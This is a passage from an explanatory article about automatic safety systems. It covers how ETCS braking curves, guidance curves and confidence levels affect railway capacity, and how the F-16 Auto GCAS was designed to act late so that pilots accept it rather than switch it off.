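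Speed limits can also be more precise. With lineside signals, a lower limit for a set of points begins at the signal, which may be well before the points. In *Optimization of Speed Changes and Its Effects on Running Time and Capacity*, Lenze and Nießen examined several sets of points and found that starting the limit at the points and displaying its exact value reduced running time significantly and also reduced the minimum time between trains.

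### Needless braking from late information

A shield can also brake for a danger that no longer exists. In Luxembourg, trains receive information about the signals ahead only when they pass a beacon. A train may therefore reach its calculated braking point before the beacon that would transmit that the line is clear, and its driver gets an instruction to brake even though every signal is green.

In *Analysis and optimisation of ETCS parameters*, Feltz and Niessen (2017) looked for the places where this would happen under the newer braking model. They aimed to adjust the correction factors so that every regular train's braking point lay beyond the first beacon that could extend its permission to proceed. A steeper braking curve moves the braking point closer to the signal, but the real brakes limit how far the factors can be adjusted. Lengthening the safety zone behind the signal also helps,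 until the service brakes become the limit.

With radio, trains can receive new permission at any time, but they depend on the connection. German trains brake automatically if the latest radio message is more than 40 seconds old.

In January 2025, more than 30,000 trains ran under ETCS in the Czech Republic, and 0.9% of them braked as a preventive safety reaction, according to the Czech Ministry of Transport's *Zavádění ETCS v České republice* (2025). ETCS was fully available throughout the journey on the other 99.1%, which suggests that many of the interventions came from technical faults rather than from drivers going too fast.

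### Drivers who brake before they have to

A human driver can respond to a shield by becoming more cautious, so a braking curve that is too permissive can slow trains down.

Many modern trains rely heavily on magnetic brakes that press on the rails in an emergency stop. This makes the emergency curve very steep, along with the permitted-speed curve that ETCS derives from it. Even full braking with the ordinary brakes may be barely enough to follow the permitted-speed curve. *Modellierung von Guidance Curves für den Digitalen Knoten Stuttgart* (Vogel, 2026) reports that many drivers in Germany and abroad therefore brake before the indication appears, and earlier than the timetable assumes. This makes journeys slightly longer and less predictable.

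To avoid this, the Stuttgart project gave its trains a guidance curve, a gentler curve that replaces the permitted speed on the driver's display wherever it is lower. It leaves the emergency limit unchanged. The aim is for drivers to need only 80 to 90% of their full service braking and to trust the display enough to follow it.

The engineers first considered a guidance curve with a constant deceleration of 0.80 m/s² for the regional trains. This would have had almost no effect, because the ETCS permitted speed curve was already stricter below about 150 km/h. ETCS places the permitted speed a fixed 4 seconds before the intervention limit, which makes the curve flatter as the train slows down. For the regional trains, the engineers settled on 0.75 m/s² between 160 and 30 km/h, with gentler braking below 30 km/h. For the suburban trains, they chose about 0.70 m/s².

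By mid-2026 the project had loaded guidance curves into more than 100 onboard computers, and drivers had completed over 25,000 km of test runs. The drivers described the curves on the two regional types as "sporty" but drivable. Vogel expects little effect on capacity, partly because the permitted stopping point usually lies beyond the platform where the train stops anyway. Deutsche Bahn did not yet have a validated simulation tool to measure this effect.

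Automatic driving could recover more of the lost capacity. An automatic controller under ETCS can ignore the warning limits meant for drivers and run closer to the point where the shield would intervene, though it still needs some margin for its own reaction time.

### Margins that railways still want to remove

The standard calculation makes other cautious assumptions. For example, it treats the whole train as if it were on the least favourable slope under any part of it. A 2% downhill slope reduces deceleration by about 0.2 m/s², so such a slope under one end of a train can lower the deceleration used in the calculation from 0.9 to 0.7 m/s².

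The calculation also takes too little account of a train that is already braking. Marek, Myslivec and Drápal (2020) argue in *Modell der ETCS-Bremskurven* that this has a very negative effect on operations and may reduce line capacity, and they propose new formulas. Marek and Bartholomeus (2024) still list actual deceleration, the worst-case slope and the treatment of slippery rails as questions for future versions in *How can ETCS braking curves be adapted to a more realistic behaviour*.

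Better brakes can also reduce the capacity lost to train protection. For its new double-deck trains, the state of Baden-Württemberg required that a single unit be able to stop from 160 km/h within 1,000 m on level track, calculated at confidence level 7. The supplier could meet the requirement with stronger brakes or more reliable ones, because both raise the safe deceleration. Förster and colleagues expect that the technology will eventually allow these trains to run less than 60 seconds apart on the approaches to Stuttgart.

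They also suggest varying the confidence level by place and situation, for example in tunnels or according to the speed limit. One value currently applies to all of Germany's radio-based lines.

### The risk that railways accept

Germany accepts a hundred times as many overruns from weak brakes by choosing level 7 instead of the default 9, but the absolute risk is still tiny. A network with 3,000 emergency stops a year would average one such overrun in about 3,300 years at level 7, and one in 330,000 years at level 9. An overrun could cause a collision only if there were something on the track ahead. On a line full of short trains, the stricter level would reduce capacity by about a tenth.

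Those figures leave out slippery rails. ERA describes braking on wet rails as extremely difficult to model, and the German setting makes no deduction for it. If $K_{\text{wet}}$ were 0.9, the full deduction would lengthen the short train's stopping distance at level 7 from about 1,070 to 1,190 m. Therefore, the true chance of an overrun in bad conditions is probably well above one in 10 million. The confidence level also excludes failures of the ETCS computer, which the specification limits separately to one dangerous failure in a billion hours.

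Railways also relax the shield just before the stopping point, where strict supervision would make trains creep. Most stopping points in the Stuttgart project have a release speed of 15 km/h, below which ETCS no longer enforces the braking curve. A train that passes the stopping point at this speed would need about 19 m to stop, assuming a deceleration of 0.6 m/s² and one second for the brakes to build up. The suburban line has at least 30 m of clear track beyond such points. In Switzerland, some lines combine low release speeds with strict enforcement, and Förster and colleagues report that drivers there approach signals very cautiously and lose time.

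Since January 2025, the Czech Republic has allowed only trains with ETCS on some lines. The national audit office found no case since then of a train passing a stop signal without permission on those lines, according to RailwayNews' *Czech ETCS Confirms Zero Stop-Signal Incidents in 2025*. Trains also exceeded 160 km/h in commercial service for the first time in the country, on two sections between Prague and České Budějovice.

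## A fighter-jet system designed not to get in the pilot's way

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a shield for fighter pilots. When an F-16 is about to hit the ground, the system takes control, rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it into a climb and hands control back. It acts about 1.5 seconds before it would be too late for this recovery to work. The engineers made it act this late because they ranked not interfering with the pilot above preventing crashes.

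Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that the system has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The company developed it with NASA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL).

### Six warning systems that changed nothing

In a controlled flight into terrain, a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be disoriented, concentrating on a target, or unconscious after a hard turn. According to Air Force Materiel Command, such accidents destroyed 87 F-16s and killed 69 people between the aircraft's introduction in 1979 and the end of Auto GCAS development.

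The Air Force first tried six different manual warning systems on the F-16, but none changed the accident rate per flight hour, according to Amy Burns, AFRL's programme manager for collision avoidance, in Air & Space Forces Magazine. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning. Many warnings also came too early, so pilots became annoyed and ignored them or switched the systems off. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) had already identified excessive nuisance warnings as the technology's main limitation.

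### How the system takes over

The first version, from 1984, used a radar altimeter, according to *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014). A radar altimeter measures height above the ground directly below, so it gives little warning of a mountain ahead. In the early 1990s the engineers switched to a digital terrain map.

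*Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP* (Skoog, 2009) describes how the system works. The navigation system locates the aircraft on the map, and the computer scans the terrain the aircraft might cross. The computer divides this area into bands by distance and keeps only the highest point in each, producing a simple profile of heights.

Meanwhile, the computer keeps predicting the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. The predicted recovery consists of a short delay, a roll to wings level, a pull at five times the force of gravity (5 g) and a climb. The prediction accounts for the aircraft's mass, configuration and available thrust. The system does nothing as long as the predicted path clears the terrain by enough to cover possible errors. When the clearance becomes too small, the autopilot flies the recovery.

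Control returns to the pilot as soon as the threat has passed. The pilot can also override the system, or start a recovery by hand when disoriented.

### Preventing collisions comes third

Skoog lists three design criteria "in order of priority":

1. Do no harm. The system may manoeuvre only if it is reasonably certain not to make the situation worse.
2. Do not impede the pilot. The system must not cause nuisance activations.
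3. Prevent collisions.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction*, which is about small private aircraft, also puts "do no harm" first and notes that this rule sounds obvious but can greatly affect a design.

Most shields for cars and trains brake when they lack information, because a needless stop is usually harmless. Auto GCAS, by contrast, checks the integrity of its data before it commands a 5 g pull, because a needless one close to the ground can be dangerous. The order of the criteria implies that the pilot should stay in control if the data are bad, even though the system may then miss a real emergency.

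### How engineers measured a nuisance

In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues define a nuisance activation as a recovery that starts before the pilot considers it necessary. To find out when pilots consider a recovery necessary, American and Swedish engineers ran flight tests in 1997. Pilots flew towards terrain under different conditions and pulled up by hand when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended.

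Niedober and colleagues report that pilots accept an automatic recovery only if it is aggressive, using much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre, and starts no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment when such a recovery would still miss the ground. The engineers concluded that the same time limit would suit any aircraft, because the predicted manoeuvre already accounts for how well each one can climb and turn.

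Earlier systems had defined a nuisance by height above the ground. A simple calculation shows why time works better. An aircraft at speed $v$ in a dive of angle $\theta$ that starts its recovery $t$ seconds before the last moment does so at a height of about

$$h = \frac{v^2}{a}(1-\cos\theta) + v\,t\sin\theta$$

where $a$ is the acceleration that bends its path upwards. A 5 g pull leaves roughly 40 m/s² after gravity. The first term is the height the aircraft loses while pulling out, and the second is the margin. The table assumes flat ground, a speed of 250 m/s (900 km/h) and wings that are already level.

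| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull | Recovery starts, 1.5 s margin | Recovery starts, 4 s margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 24 m | 89 m | 197 m |
| 30° | 209 m | 397 m | 709 m |
| 60° | 781 m | 1,106 m | 1,647 m |

A fixed height that protected a pilot in a 60° dive would rule out low flying altogether. The 4-second margin would interfere too. A pilot in a 10° dive who planned to pull out at 150 m would never notice the 1.5-second system, but the 4-second system would take over before the pilot pulled out.

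The 1.5-second limit is also why engineers could not solve the problem with a better warning. Earlier research had found that even an alert pilot needs at least 2 seconds to begin a proper recovery consistently. A warning that leaves enough time therefore comes at least half a second too early and is a nuisance. Niedober and colleagues conclude that a nuisance-free warning system is impossible, and that designers have to automate the recovery to remove the pilot's reaction time.

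### Fitting every error into 1.5 seconds

The Auto GCAS engineers started with the longest margin that pilots would tolerate, which was 1.5 seconds. This margin, which engineers call the nuisance budget, must cover all errors in the terrain map, the aircraft's measured position and the predicted manoeuvre. Railway engineers work in the opposite order, choosing how much confidence they need in the brakes and then accepting the braking distance that follows.

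An error in height uses up more of the budget in a shallow dive. If the map shows the ground 30 m too low, the system has to start the recovery earlier by

$$\frac{30}{v\sin\theta}$$

seconds to compensate. At 250 m/s, that is 0.14 seconds in a 60° dive but 0.69 seconds in a 10° dive, or nearly half the budget. A roll that takes 0.3 seconds longer than predicted uses up about another 0.3 seconds. If the errors add up to more than 1.5 seconds, the aircraft can hit the ground even though the recovery started when it was supposed to.

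The late trigger therefore barely affects the mission, but it makes the shield depend heavily on accurate data. In the 10° dive, a 4-second margin could tolerate a map error of about 170 m, compared with 65 m for the 1.5-second margin.

More accurate data can improve safety without making the system trigger earlier. Edwards AFB's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes small changes since 2010 to the predicted paths, automatic recoveries and height buffers. These changes extended the system's protection and reduced the potential for nuisance activations.

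### Diving at mountains

By 2009, one experimental F-16 had made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries over 22 years of work, with more than 40 evaluation pilots. In 1995, the system prevented the loss of that aircraft.

The final research programme flew a two-seat F-16 at speeds from 200 knots to its maximum, in dives of up to 90°, upright and inverted, and with different loads under the wings. Skoog's test plan measured how much the navigation, map and autopilot each contributed to the total error. It also checked that recoveries stayed within what a pilot's body can withstand.

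These tests were dangerous because the crew had to fly at a mountain and wait for the automatic recovery to start. The team simulated every run first. The early runs left the crew at least 4 seconds to pull up by hand if the recovery failed to start. For selected runs that copied real accidents, the team planned to reduce this margin to 3, 2 and finally 1.5 seconds, but would stop reducing it if the crew became uncomfortable. Staff in a control room on the ground monitored height, dive angle, bank and speed, and could call off a run.

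Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* reports over 141 flight hours and more than 1,600 automatic recoveries. The team also flew very low to look for nuisance activations. On the last flight, a Lockheed engineer named Canney watched the jet kick up dirt from the desert floor without triggering the system.

Canney had helped to design the system since 1989, but test pilots gave similar accounts. They told Koltai and colleagues in interviews that Auto GCAS does not act sooner than they would themselves. This is good evidence that the system rarely interferes, although the pilots had worked on the project and, as the researchers acknowledge, may have been biased in its favour.

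### A shield that pilots can switch off

Pilots can turn Auto GCAS off, so its benefit depends on how many leave it on. If it is on in a share $u$ of the situations that would otherwise end in a ground collision, and prevents a share $p$ of the collisions in those situations, it prevents a share $u \times p$ of all ground collisions.

The designers aimed for $p$ = 98%, based on past accidents. Suppose an earlier trigger raised this to 100% but annoyed pilots so much that they switched the system off in a tenth of dangerous situations. It would prevent 90% of collisions, compared with 98% for a late trigger that everyone leaves on. The earlier trigger would save more lives only if pilots kept it on more than 98% of the time. They would be most tempted to switch it off when flying low or manoeuvring hard, which is when they need it most.

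ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021) reports that pilots fiercely resisted the system, despite its potential to save lives. Koltai and colleagues heard that some people in the Air Force believed ground collisions weed out weak pilots. Test pilots tended to describe the system as useful for their colleagues, without mentioning their own safety. Crashes of aircraft that did not have the system also fed rumours that it did not work.

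In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the absence of false alarms contributed most to their trust in the system. The pilots also valued that it levels the wings and pulls up, the same escape manoeuvre they are trained to fly.

Too much trust in the system can lead pilots to take more risks. Three of the 15 test pilots in the study by Koltai and colleagues thought Auto GCAS would change how pilots fly, and one reported being more comfortable flying lower because of it. If the system stops 98% of collisions, pilots would have to get into 50 times as many dangerous situations to cancel out the benefit. That is very unlikely, but a smaller change in behaviour would still reduce the benefit. The 98% figure is also based on past accidents, so it might not apply to the extra risks pilots take.

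### The case for acting earlier

The main argument for a more cautious trigger is that the 1.5-second limit is based on what alert, highly skilled test pilots found comfortable, while the system exists for pilots who are disoriented or unconscious. Those pilots lose nothing if the recovery starts two seconds early, and they gain protection against a faulty map.

The failure of the warning systems is also weaker evidence for a late trigger than it seems. They failed partly because pilots switched them off and partly because incapacitated pilots could not respond. An early automatic recovery would not need a response from the pilot, so the unchanged accident rate under the warning systems doesn't show how well such a recovery would work.

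The designers reply that the computer cannot tell a disoriented pilot from one who is deliberately diving low, so an early trigger would interrupt both. This would be more disruptive than an early warning, which a pilot can ignore, because the system would take control of the aircraft, perhaps in the middle of an attack. If pilots then switched the system off, they would not get the extra protection.

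The possible gain from a better trigger is also small. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to ground collisions. If the system prevents 98% of those, even a perfect trigger could prevent only the remaining 2%, or about 1.5% of the original total. This favours the late trigger as long as the 98% holds in service. But that figure comes from an analysis of past accidents, and it would be lower if errors in the data often exceeded the budget.

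A visual cue offers a partial compromise. When the system detects a possible collision, two arrowheads appear at the sides of the pilot's head-up display, then move towards each other and meet when the recovery begins. Some test pilots liked the arrowheads because they give a pilot the chance to pull up before the system does. Others feared that pilots would use them to judge how close to the ground they could fly. Most pilots who test systems during development wanted the arrowheads off by default, while most who test systems for operational use wanted them on.

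### Saves, and the crashes outside its reach

Lockheed Martin gives the highest count, at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that the head of the company's Israeli branch gave the same figures when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system. AFRL's page lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. One of the pilots was a student who passed out in a high-speed manoeuvre while training with the Arizona Air National Guard. The system rolled his F-16 upright and began to pull up, and he came round in time to help.

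These totals count only successes, so calculating how often the system works in service would also require the number of aircraft that hit the ground with it switched on.

Auto GCAS relies on GPS and its terrain database, and is designed only to prevent collisions with the ground. Mid-air collisions account for about 24% of F-16 losses, according to AFRL. The laboratory has developed a combined system that also avoids other aircraft, again by manoeuvring at the last possible moment so that pilots can still practise close combat. It performed well in flight tests in 2017. But each aircraft needs the positions of the others, and AFRL still lacked a fast, encrypted data link suitable for everyday operations when it was preparing tests on the F-35 for 2022.

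Many fighters also flew for years without this protection. The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to its newer F-16s in 2014, about 30 years after the first version, and the F-35 followed in 2019. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported in September 2026 that the US Navy was about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers.
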